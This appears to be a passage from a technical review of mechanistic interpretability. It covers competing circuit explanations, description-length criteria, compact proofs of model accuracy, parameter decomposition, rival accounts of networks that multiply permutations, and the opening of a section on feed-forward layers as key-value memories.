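Requiring a circuit to match more of the model's behaviour can rule out many alternatives. Chen and colleagues ran another search method with two different goals. When circuits only had to produce the right answer on the indirect-object task, the two least similar circuits had an edge overlap of 6.4%. When circuits had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the overlap rose to 34%. On a task about completing Python documentation, it rose from 10.9% to 34.4%. Under the stricter goal, some circuits still differed in most of their edges.

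It also helps to test exactly the edges that an account names. Some evaluations keep all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including ones the search rejected. In the largest Pythia model, keeping them all raised the accuracy of the edges common to all token classes by 85 percentage points.

A better control can show that part of a patching effect is just disruption. In Yavuz's riddles, patching the selected neurons with activations from a different riddle removed a median of 85–92% of the right answer's lead, about half the effect of the matching patch. Patching random neurons had missed this disruption because it never changed the preferred answer, which seemed to show that the selected neurons carry the intermediate answer.

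Agreeing on a standard procedure removes only part of the disagreement. Fixing the metric, the most influential of Mahale's choices, reduced disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%, and fixing any other single choice reduced it by about 3 points at most. Researchers also can't just pick the smallest circuit. Méloux and colleagues point out that one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different account, and sparsity did not single out one account in their experiments. A small circuit can also be fairly accurate without working the way the model does, as is probably true of the three-edge circuit in GPT-2.

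Makou and colleagues note that different circuits could arise because the search is unstable, because several subgraphs are each sufficient, or because the model contains independent routes. They have evidence for the first two, but they say that establishing the third would require removing several circuits together.

### When a tie is harmless

Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for cases in which the evidence does not settle which of several theories is true. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which physicists can write in two forms. Take a mass $m$ at position $x$ on a spring of stiffness $k$. The Lagrangian form uses position and velocity:

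$$L = \tfrac12 m\dot{x}^2 - \tfrac12 kx^2$$

The mass follows a path for which small changes to the path leave the total of $L$ over time unchanged, to first order. The Hamiltonian form uses position and momentum $p$, and starts from the total energy:

$$H = \frac{p^2}{2m} + \tfrac12 kx^2, \qquad \dot{x} = \frac{p}{m}, \qquad \dot{p} = -kx$$

Both accounts lead to $m\ddot{x} = -kx$, so no measurement of the mass could favour one over the other. Méloux and colleagues treat them as incompatible theories about what exists. One could also call them a single theory written in two ways, because physicists can translate between them. The tie is harmless on either view because both forms give the same predictions.

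The OR and AND readings of the averaging neuron are a bit like this. Two researchers could agree about its activation on every input and differ only about where to round. Most ties between circuits are different, because researchers can read and change every number in a network. If two accounts disagree about which neurons affect the answer, some intervention will tell them apart, even if nobody has tried it yet. Such accounts are tied only on the tests run so far, though there may be far too many interventions to try them all.

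Until an experiment distinguishes the accounts, whether it matters which one is correct depends on how the account will be used. Almost any of Makou and colleagues' circuits would do for a researcher who only wants to know whether a Pythia model can copy a rare word. But stopping the copying by deleting a circuit requires knowing whether the model could still copy the word without it.

Accounts that tie on the test prompts can also make different predictions about new ones. If the three-edge circuit does work by counting names, it should give nearly the same answer when the earlier words of the sentence are shuffled. Wang and colleagues found that the full model relies heavily on where the names appear, so shuffling could easily change its answer.

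## Comparing accounts by how much they compress

When two accounts pass the same tests, the longer one may have passed only because it had more room to fit the results. A researcher can rescue any account by adding exceptions to it. The extreme case is a table of every input and its activations, which gets everything right and explains nothing. But shortness can't be the only criterion, because the shortest account of all leaves everything out. The minimum description length principle therefore also counts the bits needed to correct the account's mistakes:

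$$L = L(\text{account}) + L(\text{errors} \mid \text{account})$$

Suppose two accounts predict a neuron's activation from the input. Account A takes 300 bits to write down and narrows each activation to 1,024 equally likely values, so specifying the actual value takes another 10 bits per observation. Account B takes 900 bits to write down but narrows each activation to four equally likely values, so it needs only 2 more bits per observation. For $n$ observations the totals are $300 + 10n$ and $900 + 2n$ bits, which both equal 1,050 when $n$ is 75. With fewer observations, A compresses better. With more, B does, and at 1,000 observations B's total is 2,900 bits and A's is 10,300.

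The result also depends on the coding language. If account B uses cosines and the language has a built-in cosine function, B might take 500 bits and compress the data better beyond 25 observations. If B has to define cosines from scratch, it might take 1,700 bits and compress better only beyond 175. The choice of language would therefore determine which account compresses better at 100 observations, but it would hardly matter at a million, because an account's definitions are counted only once.

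But more data doesn't help if neither account makes errors, as with the two formulas for XOR. Using only AND, OR and NOT, "x or y, and not both" takes four operations and "x but not y, or y but not x" takes five. If the language also has a "but not" operation, both take three.

Researchers also have to choose what to compress. If a network does modular addition perfectly, the shortest account of its outputs is "add and take the remainder", which doesn't help them choose between the Clock and the Pizza. The compressed description has to cover something inside the network, such as its activations or weights.

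### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure compression by computing time instead of bits. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they use an account to write a verifier, a program that reads a network's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy over all possible inputs. They prove that the bound is valid whatever the weights are, so a wrong account can't produce a bound that is too high, but it will probably produce a weak one. They judge an account by how close the bound is to the true accuracy and how fast the verifier runs.

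The simplest verifier runs the network on every input, which requires no understanding of the network. A faster one has to skip inputs, and the account explains why this is safe. Where the account doesn't cover part of the network or is only roughly right, the verifier assumes the worst case. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, because it sets the unexplained parts of the network to whatever values would hurt its performance most.

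The method was tested on 151 small transformers that output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The proposed account is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4.

| Verifier | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
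| Partial account | $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Full account | $2^{21}$ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |

Brute force checks all $64^4$, or about 17 million, sequences. The partial account separates where the head attends, what it copies and what bypasses it. Gross and colleagues use this separation to prove that if the network handles certain simpler sequences correctly, it must also handle a mixed sequence correctly. For instance, if it is right on sequences such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30), whatever the order of their first three numbers, it must be right on (10, 20, 50, 30). The verifier then needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers.

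The full account adds that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to. The verifier can then group all sufficiently small numbers together and use the worst case for what the head copies from them. Verification is about 16 times faster than with the partial account, but the bound drops to 70.2%. It drops because the account is only approximately true, so the bound has to cover the case where all the small deviations work against the right answer.

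Neither account is better overall here, since one gives a tighter bound and the other a faster proof. An account is clearly better only if it does better on one measure without doing worse on the other, as happened with networks that multiply permutations. Gross and colleagues found that the same verifier tended to give tighter bounds for networks that fitted the account more closely. This is some evidence that the bound measures faithfulness, although for the verifier with the clearest trend, closeness of fit explained only 41% of the variation.

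### A feed-forward layer as numerical integration

Those transformers had no feed-forward layer, which is the harder part to compress. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, tackled one in networks with fixed attention, the kind that tend to learn the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues had shown that the layer doubles the angle of the midpoint, but they had checked this by running it on every pair of inputs. Yip and colleagues explain how the doubling works using the identity

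$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b) + \phi)\big]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the signal the network needs, and the left-hand side is the area under a curve. Adding up thin rectangles gives an estimate of that area, and on this account each neuron corresponds to one rectangle. The neuron's phase $\phi_i$ sets the rectangle's position, and its weights set the width. The identity requires each neuron's output phase to be twice its input phase, which was almost exactly true in the trained network. The phases were also spread roughly evenly around the circle, as a good estimate requires.

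The account leads to an error bound that a verifier can compute in time linear in the number of parameters, without running the layer on the 3,481 pairs of inputs. ReLU$(x)$ is half of $x$ plus half of $|x|$. The first term is linear and easy to handle exactly. For the second, the slope of the curve is never more than 2, whatever $a$, $b$ and $c$ are, so the error of each rectangle can't exceed a limit set by its width and position. Adding these limits together gives a bound that covers every possible sum.

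For the network's four main frequencies, the proven upper bound on the error was between 0.48 and 0.70 of the average size of the signal, while the actual error was 0.03 to 0.05. Yip and colleagues count any bound below 1 as informative, so theirs qualify, but they are 10 to 16 times the actual error. They are this loose because a region with too many rectangles often sits next to one with too few, so the errors partly cancel, and nobody has found a way to prove how much without heavy computation.

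Of 151 networks trained the same way, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Among these 100, the actual errors were below 0.1 for 82% of the main frequencies. The median bound for those frequencies was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a naive bound. So the account describes many of these networks well, but not all.

### Attempts to scale the proofs

Gross and colleagues had to write each kind of proof by hand, which would be impractical for a language model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) instead proposes a general procedure for turning any crosscoder into a proof, which would work for every model that has a crosscoder. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, except that it reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of features.

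The recipe works in principle, but the bounds for a whole model are vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing, because errors build up too quickly from layer to layer. If each layer can double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own, the bound on the error after ten layers is about 10, a thousand times the error of one layer. The bounds were informative within a single feed-forward layer of a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories.

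Much of the error comes from features that act on the same neuron at the same time. The researchers trained a crosscoder with a penalty for this overlap, then kept only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer. This preserved 63% of what the full reconstruction achieved, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. But a heavier penalty made the full reconstruction worse.

Other groups prove less ambitious statements. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, bound how far sparse autoencoders and similar stand-ins can depart from the language model when someone replaces words with synonyms. In GPT-2 the gap grew in later layers, and attacks also found large errors there, so the verifier wasn't merely overestimating it. Retraining one autoencoder with the verifier in mind cut its bound by about 90%. Their method still treats each layer separately,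 because verifiers can't yet track the inputs through a full model. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, certify statements about attention for small changes around one input. Guarantees like these could show that an account is unreliable near a particular sentence, but unlike the proofs for the small transformers, they don't cover the rest of the inputs.

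### Searching for the shortest description of the weights

Parameter decomposition uses description length to generate accounts as well as compare them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced it with a method called APD, which splits a network's weights $\theta$ into a sum of parts:

$$\theta \approx \sum_c P_c$$

The parts should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any input, and each one should be simple. Using few, simple parts is a proxy for having a short description of what the network uses on each input. A part may spread over many neurons or several layers, so mechanisms don't have to follow the architecture's divisions.

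APD recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, up to small errors. It was impractical beyond toy models because each part took as much memory as the whole network and the method worked only for a narrow range of hyperparameters. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the large parts with rank-one matrices, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes one. It also trained a small network to predict which parts are needed for a given input, and checked the predictions by removing random amounts of the other parts.

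The latest version, VPD, chooses those removals adversarially, searching for the combination that does the most damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) gives a good reason for this. A decomposition could have a separate part for every training example, built to give the right output on that example. It would look extremely short because it would need only one part per input, but it would be a lookup table. An adversary can expose this by switching the supposedly irrelevant parts back on, which interferes with the output.

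VPD found about 10,000 parts in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, and the model needed an average of 205 of them for each token. But with only the needed parts switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8–12% of its training. Adversarial search changed the outputs moderately after 20 steps and severely degraded them after 320.

In one example, a simple account of a model's prediction failed an adversarial test. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without an adversary found six parts that raise this to 0.895 when the others are removed. These parts form two pathways, one that carries the fact that a princess is female and one that detects that a verb like "lost" often comes before such a pronoun. When an adversary could partly restore the removed parts, the probability fell below 0.0005.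 A search with an adversary kept 150 parts, which gave a probability of 0.443 under attack.

The six parts are enough to produce the word, but they are a poor account of how the model normally produces it. Braun and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the work on circuits, which would include the small circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2. The right number of parts may not be 150 either. Braun and colleagues concede that an unlimited adversary can exploit random interference between parts to reject decompositions that most researchers would consider correct, and they don't know how strong the adversary should be.

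They also say that they minimise the length of the list of weights used on an input, when they should minimise the length of a description of the calculation those weights perform. They have no general way to measure the length of that description. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) gives a condition under which minimising a simpler measure is guaranteed to improve an explanation, but it leaves describing and validating the parts to future work.

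### Whether the shorter account is the truer one

Nothing guarantees that a trained network has a short description. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the idea that such descriptions exist a belief that guides the field, and notes that researchers share no formal definition of a mechanistic description. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors in a network don't build up.

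A defender of the criterion can reply that it only compares accounts and doesn't need either to be short. If the network is messy, every account will need many corrections, and the one with the smallest total length is still the best summary. The reply is fair when the code covers the network's internals, because correcting the errors in an account of the wrong mechanism then adds to its length. It fails when two accounts make equally few errors, because the shorter one is then more likely to be true only if networks tend to learn mechanisms that are short in the chosen language.

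Short accounts can also leave out a small detail that matters. In the main network that Yip and colleagues studied, a single frequency explained more than 96% of the variation in most neurons' inputs. An account with only that frequency predicts Pizza logits, but the Clock formula explained 98% of the variation in the network's actual logits, while the Pizza formula explained 86%. This is because a weak second wave at twice the main frequency makes up for the Pizza's weakness on nearly opposite pairs.

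Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a related problem in transformers trained on balanced brackets and on code. Simplified versions of the models matched the originals on familiar kinds of data but diverged on new ones, sometimes failing where the originals succeeded and sometimes doing better.

Counting errors doesn't fully protect against this, because rare errors add little to the total. Suppose describing what a network does on one input in 10,000 takes an extra 600 bits and saves 100 bits each time that input occurs. The savings would offset the extra length only after about 60,000 observations, even if the rare behaviour was a hidden backdoor. The behaviour would also barely affect a bound on average accuracy. Researchers can give rare cases more weight, and Gross and colleagues say their proofs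 extend easily to other input distributions, but someone has to know which cases to include.

Turning an account into a proof also takes judgement. Suppose a verifier needs the lowest possible value of $y + (-y)$, where $y$ is either 0 or 10. Minimizing each term separately gives 0 and −10, for a total of −10. Combining the terms first gives the correct answer, 0. A trick based on this raised the guaranteed accuracy of the full account from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of computation. The account of the network hadn't changed, so a rival account could easily have lost just because its proof was less ingenious.

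Since the bounds are always valid, turning an account into a proof clumsily can only make the account look worse than it is. A tight bound that is fast to compute is good evidence for the parts of the account that the proof uses, but a weak bound may only mean that nobody has found a better way to turn the account into a proof. A fixed recipe like the one for crosscoders would treat competing accounts more equally, but it can't yet choose between accounts of a whole model for which all its bounds are vacuous.

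## A dispute worked through: networks that multiply permutations

Gross and colleagues proposed compact proofs as a way to compare accounts, and researchers had a chance to use them in a dispute about a small network that learns to multiply permutations. In 2023 and 2024, three groups trained the same kind of network on the same task and explained it in three different ways. Few networks are easier to study, since this one has a single hidden layer, researchers can run it on every input, and mathematicians understand the task thoroughly. Even so, the third account fits only about half of the networks.

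### The task and the network

A permutation is a rearrangement. For four cards in the order 1 2 3 4, one permutation swaps the first and third cards and another reverses the row. Swapping and then reversing gives 4 1 2 3, while reversing and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1, so the order of the steps matters, unlike in addition.

Five cards have 120 permutations, which together form the group S5. (A group is a set of operations in which doing any two in a row gives another operation in the set, and every operation has one that undoes it.) The network receives two permutations, $x$ and $y$, and has to output $xy$, which means "do $y$, then $x$". It has 128 hidden neurons. Neuron $i$ has one number $l_i(x)$ for each possible left input and another, $r_i(y)$, for each possible right input. It adds the two, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by a third number, $u_i(z)$, to get its contribution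 to the logit of each answer $z$:

$$f(z \mid x, y) = \sum_i u_i(z)\,\text{ReLU}\big[l_i(x) + r_i(y)\big]$$

Most versions also add a constant for each answer. Three lists of 120 numbers describe a neuron completely. The dispute is about what patterns these lists follow and how the neurons work together.

### First account: multiplying matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) bases its account on representations in the mathematical sense. A representation assigns each element $x$ of a group a matrix $\rho(x)$, so that multiplying the matrices for two elements gives the matrix for their product, $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$.

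Rotations are an easy example. The matrix for a turn by an angle $\theta$ is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying the matrices for 30° and 60° gives the one for 90°. The trace, which is the sum of the entries on the diagonal, is $2\cos\theta$. It is largest when there is no turn at all.

A permutation of five cards also has a matrix, a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones in which each 1 marks a card's old and new places. Its trace is the number of cards that stay put. All of these matrices leave the vector (1,1,1,1,1) unchanged, and removing that direction leaves 4 × 4 matrices whose traces are smaller by 1. These smaller matrices make up the standard representation, which is irreducible, meaning that it doesn't split into smaller representations. S5 has seven irreducible representations, with dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One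 of the one-dimensional ones is the sign, which is +1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the others.

According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network looks up $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$, uses its ReLUs to multiply them into $\rho(xy)$, and then computes the trace of $\rho(xy)\rho(z^{-1})$ for every possible answer $z$, where $z^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $z$. The trace is largest when $z = xy$, because the product is then the identity matrix. In modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the Clock is a special case of this algorithm.

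Their evidence came mainly from one network. The traces of the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variation in its logits. The lists for the inputs could have spanned 120 dimensions but stayed within the 17 spanned by the entries of these two representations. Of the 128 neurons, 119 belonged to the standard representation and 7 to the sign, and 2 never fired. Removing the part of the activations that corresponds to the standard $\rho(xy)$ raised the loss from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 from guessing evenly. Removing the parts that correspond to $\rho(x)$ and $\rho(y)$ made no difference.

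Finding the entries of $\rho(xy)$ in the activations doesn't show that the neurons multiply matrices, which is the only difficult step in the algorithm. The last layer is linear, so if the logits follow the traces, those entries have to be present in the activations however the network produced them.

### Second account: checking where cards go

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) used the same set-up for S5 and for permutations of six elements, but reached a different conclusion. Their account uses subgroups and cosets. Of the 24 permutations of four cards, six leave the last card where it is. Doing any two of these in a row also leaves it there, so the six form a smaller group, called a subgroup. Following each of the six with a swap of the first and last places gives the six permutations that move the last card to the front, which form a coset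 of the subgroup. There are four such cosets, one for each place the last card could end up. Doing the swap beforehand gives a second kind of coset, which groups permutations by which card ends up last.

In one example, a neuron tests whether the combined permutation $xy$ takes the fifth card to the front. Permutation $y$ acts first and takes the fifth card to some place $p$. Permutation $x$ then brings the card from some place $q$ to the front. The test succeeds when $p$ and $q$ are the same.

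| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $l(x)$ if $x$ brings the card from this place to the front | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| $r(y)$ if $y$ takes the fifth card to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If both places are 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0. If $y$ takes the fifth card to place 4 but $x$ brings the card from place 2 to the front, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4. The sum is zero only when the places match. A single neuron can't reliably distinguish a match from a mismatch, because ReLU also turns negative sums into zero. The network therefore needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. Together the two neurons give the absolute value of the sum.

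When such a neuron fires, the fifth card cannot have moved to the front, and the neuron raises the logits of all the answers consistent with this. There are 25 pairs of starting and final positions, and ruling out the wrong ones leaves a single permutation.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on the larger group. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups for the one whose cosets fitted it best. Most neurons had almost identical values within each coset. Removing the neurons that lacked this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the S5 networks.

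This account also explains much of the evidence for the first one. The trace of the standard representation for $xyz^{-1}$ equals the number of cards that $xy$ and $z$ send to the same place, minus 1. Each of these agreements is a coset that $xy$ and $z$ share, so a network that counts them will have logits that follow the trace without multiplying any matrices. Lists that are constant on cosets also tend to involve only a few representations, which explains why the neurons concentrated on those few. The ablations fit both accounts equally well, because the same weights matter in each. Stander and colleagues could not replicate the rest of the evidence. Apart from the sign, they found no lookup table of matrices and no indication of matrix multiplication.

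The first account also doesn't predict the coset pattern. Under that account, a neuron could hold the trace, for example, which is a combination of matrix entries but isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup larger than the identity alone.

### The interventions and a control

Stander and colleagues then altered their trained networks to test the coset account. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. (This is a different Wu from the one who replied to Makelov and colleagues.) Since 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the numbers modulo 53 are zero alone and the whole group, so these networks can't be using the coset algorithm. The figures are averages over 128 runs for each task.

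| Change | S5: accuracy | S5: loss | Modulo 53: accuracy | Modulo 53: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Swap left and right embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip the sign of both | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Flip the sign of the left only | 0% | 22.4 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
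| Add noise averaging 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.8% | 1.79 |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.2% | 0.78 |

Every change had an effect in the same direction on both kinds of network. The coset account predicts the S5 results, but they would probably have been much the same if the account were false.

This is because both kinds of network depend on an absolute value. If $s$ is the sum of the left and right values, ReLU gives half of $s$ plus half of $|s|$. Wu and colleagues point out that the $s$ terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, leaving only the $|s|$ terms. Flipping both signs doesn't change $|s|$, but flipping one turns the sum into a difference and ruins the answer. Swapping the embeddings breaks both networks because each learned its left and right embeddings separately, and nothing makes them interchangeable. So the interventions mostly test whether a network uses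 absolute values, which the Pizza account of modular addition also requires.

The same reasoning settles a discrepancy in Stander and colleagues' report. Their text describes the loss after the switch to absolute values as half the original, but their table has it falling by a factor of about five million. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value roughly doubles every logit, and doubling the logits roughly squares a small loss. For a network with a loss of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶, the result should be between about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 4 × 10⁻¹², depending on how evenly the wrong answers share the remaining probability. The table's figure is in this range, so the text is almost certainly wrong. (The text also has accuracy dropping to 0 after the embedding swap. The table's 1% is about what guessing among 120 answers would give.)

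One could defend the coset account by loosening it. McCracken and colleagues count the coset circuits in S5 as a case of their own algorithm, which uses approximate cosets that exist for prime numbers too. On that reading, the modulo-53 networks are not a counterexample. But the interventions can't distinguish the loose version from the strict one either, and the loose version specifies less about what each neuron does.

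### Third account: vectors that change places

Wu and colleagues found a pattern that both earlier groups had missed, in which the matrices of a representation $\rho$ rearrange a set of vectors among themselves. They call such a set a $\rho$-set. The three corners of an equilateral triangle are a small example. Each permutation of three cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of the triangle, whose matrix moves the corners onto one another. For four cards, the shape is a tetrahedron, which Wu and colleagues extracted directly from the weights of a network trained on four-card permutations. For five cards, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

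In the third account, each neuron has two corners, $b$ and $b'$, and a direction $a$. Up to scaling, its three lists are

$$l(x) = b^\top\rho(x)\,a, \qquad r(y) = -a^\top\rho(y)\,b', \qquad u(z) = -b^\top\rho(z)\,b'$$

The first is the position along $a$ of the corner that $x$ moves to $b$. The second is minus the position along $a$ of the corner to which $y$ moves $b'$. They add up to zero when these corners are the same, that is, when $xy$ takes $b'$ to $b$. This is the coset test again, and measuring the five corners along a suitable direction would give the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in Stander and colleagues' example.

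The lists are also combinations of entries from a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues prove that a single list has this form exactly when it fits both of the earlier patterns. Neither pattern is enough by itself. For example, adding 1 to all five values in the coset example would keep them constant on cosets but mix in a second representation, which the trained neurons don't do.

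The bigger advance is in explaining how the neurons work together. The coset account requires the left and right values to cancel for the right pairs, but it doesn't say how far from zero they should be for the others, and it puts little constraint on $u(z)$. In the third account, all the neurons for a representation share the same direction $a$, and every pair of corners has a neuron, or several that add up to the same weight. Adding up all the pairs and relabelling the corners gives

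$$f(z \mid x,y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\, b'\ \text{ReLU}\big[a^\top(b - b')\big]$$

The inputs now appear only in $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, which leaves every card in place exactly when $z = xy$. So if the network gets one pair of inputs right, it gets all 14,400 right by the same margin.

An example shows why the right answer wins. Suppose the five corners have positions 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The product of a corner with itself is 4/5, and the product of two different corners is −1/5. For the right answer, the pairs with $b = b'$ contribute nothing because the ReLU is zero, and every other pair contributes a fifth of its ReLU value, for a total of 8. A wrong answer matches some different corners, and each of those pairs contributes −4/5 of its ReLU value instead of +1/5, so the closest wrong answers score 6.

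This algorithm needs less than full matrix multiplication. With a single direction $a$, the left lists contain only the four coordinates of $\rho(x)a$, rather than the 16 entries of $\rho(x)$, and the right lists are equally short. This would explain why Stander and colleagues couldn't find a lookup table for the matrices. Chughtai and colleagues were right about which representations the network uses, but the network probably doesn't multiply two complete matrices as they proposed.

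### What the proofs showed

To test the accounts, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5 and turned both the second and third accounts into verifiers. The verifier for the third account builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly. The idealised network's margin is the same for every input, so one run is enough to find it. The verifier then calculates a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones, and counts the input pairs where the margin exceeds this limit. The real network must be right on all of those pairs.

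| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |
| Third account, all networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Third account, the 55% of networks that fit it | 91.7% | not reported separately |

Although the bound averaged 50.4%, it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for nearly all the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that they departed from the account in two ways. In some, the direction $a$ varied between neurons. These networks tended to have a higher loss and larger weights, as if training had reached a worse solution. In others, some pairs of corners had no neuron.

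The 55% figure is more informative than the 91.7%. The proof depends on the same two conditions that define the 55%, so it would be surprising if the networks that met them did badly. The 0.75 seconds does not include the work of finding the corners and directions, which the researchers repeated several times for each network, keeping the version with the best bound. The time saving therefore applies only to checking an account that someone has already found.

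Still, a bound near 100% is strong evidence that the real network is close to the idealised one, and a different test supports this. In the networks that fit the account, replacing all the weights with idealised ones lowered the loss.

The coset account's 0% is much weaker evidence against it. Wu and colleagues made some effort to be fair, for instance by training networks without the constant for each answer, which the account doesn't mention. But they concede that some of their verifier's worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. The 0% does show that the account is incomplete, because it leaves a lot unspecified as Stander and colleagues stated it. But all 100 networks had the coset pattern, including those that the third account doesn't fit, so the 0% isn't a reason to call the coset account false.

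The same is true of the first account's pattern, so the two older descriptions of individual neurons apply more widely than the third account's description of how the neurons combine. The third account also did worse on some other groups. It failed to explain 48% of the networks for permutations of four cards and 78% of those for the 60 even permutations of five cards.

### Which representations the networks learn

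The third account explained a puzzling result that its proofs didn't depend on. Chughtai and colleagues had trained 50 networks on S5 and counted which representations they learned. They found that the sign and standard representations were the most common, but could not explain why networks learned the standard representation much more often than the standard-sign, which multiplies each standard matrix by the permutation's sign. Both have four dimensions, and the standard-sign would perform better for the same total size of weights.

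Wu and colleagues answer that the standard-sign representation needs more neurons. Multiplying by −1 sends a corner to the opposite side of the shape, so the smallest set that the matrices rearrange has ten vectors, the five corners and their opposites. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair, which makes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the standard-sign, out of the 128 available. They report that ranking the representations by the size of their smallest set, but not by dimension, gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learned them.

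This is good support for the account, since nobody designed it to fit those counts, but it can't explain everything. One of the five-dimensional representations needs a set of 12, or 144 neurons, yet some of the 50 networks learned it, about as often as they learned the standard-sign representation. If those networks had 128 neurons like the main one, they can't have contained a complete circuit for it. They may be more cases of missing pairs. The six-dimensional representation would need 400 neurons, and none of the networks learned it.

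The ranking may also depend on the width of the network. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, trained very wide networks on permutations of four elements and found that higher-dimensional representations were more common. They explain that these representations take up a larger share of the random starting weights, and training amplifies that advantage. The two results are compatible, because a very wide network has more neurons than it needs. He and colleagues also used squaring instead of ReLU, and counted neurons rather than networks, which Chughtai and colleagues had counted.

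Their main result is a proof that if the network starts with small outputs and trains on every pair of inputs, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single representation. The neuron's matrix of coefficients also has rank one, so two vectors are enough to describe it, as in $b^\top\rho(x)a$. This agrees with what Wu and colleagues had observed in individual neurons. The proof applies to every finite group, but only for networks that square their inputs and with an approximation to the usual loss.

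*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) goes further and describes the rank-one property as essentially equivalent to the claim that neurons implement $\rho$-sets. That seems too strong. Any vector $b$ belongs to a set that the group permutes, the set of all its images under the group, but for S5 that set can have up to 120 members. The rank-one property doesn't explain why trained networks learn sets of five, or why their neurons are constant on cosets.

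It also leaves open how the neurons combine in the networks that Wu and colleagues couldn't explain. They speculate that the networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms, much as the feed-forward layers in modular addition approximate an integral. The proportion of such networks may depend on the training method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that a change to the learning rule made S5 networks spread their computation more evenly over their circuits, raising a measure of participation from 0.699 to 0.973. Test accuracy was 100% with either rule.

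## Whether feed-forward layers are memories

In the networks that add numbers or multiply permutations, the feed-forward layer does a calculation. A language model also has to produce facts it can't derive from anything else, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Many researchers believe that feed-forward layers are memories for such facts, but they use "memory" for several claims that need different evidence. One is that a layer works as a lookup, in which neurons detect patterns in the text and make certain words more likely. Another is that each fact is stored in particular neurons or layers that researchers can find. Some also argue that if editing a layer changes a fact the model produces, the layer must have stored that fact.

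### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write the layer (leaving out constant terms) as

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position and $f$ is a non-linear function such as ReLU. Each neuron has a key $k_i$, which is a row of the first matrix, and a value $v_i$, which is a row of the second. The neuron compares the input with its key and adds its value to the residual stream in proportion to the match. If $x \cdot k_1 = 2$ and $x \cdot k_2 = -1$, ReLU turns the −1 into zero and the two neurons together add $2v_1$.

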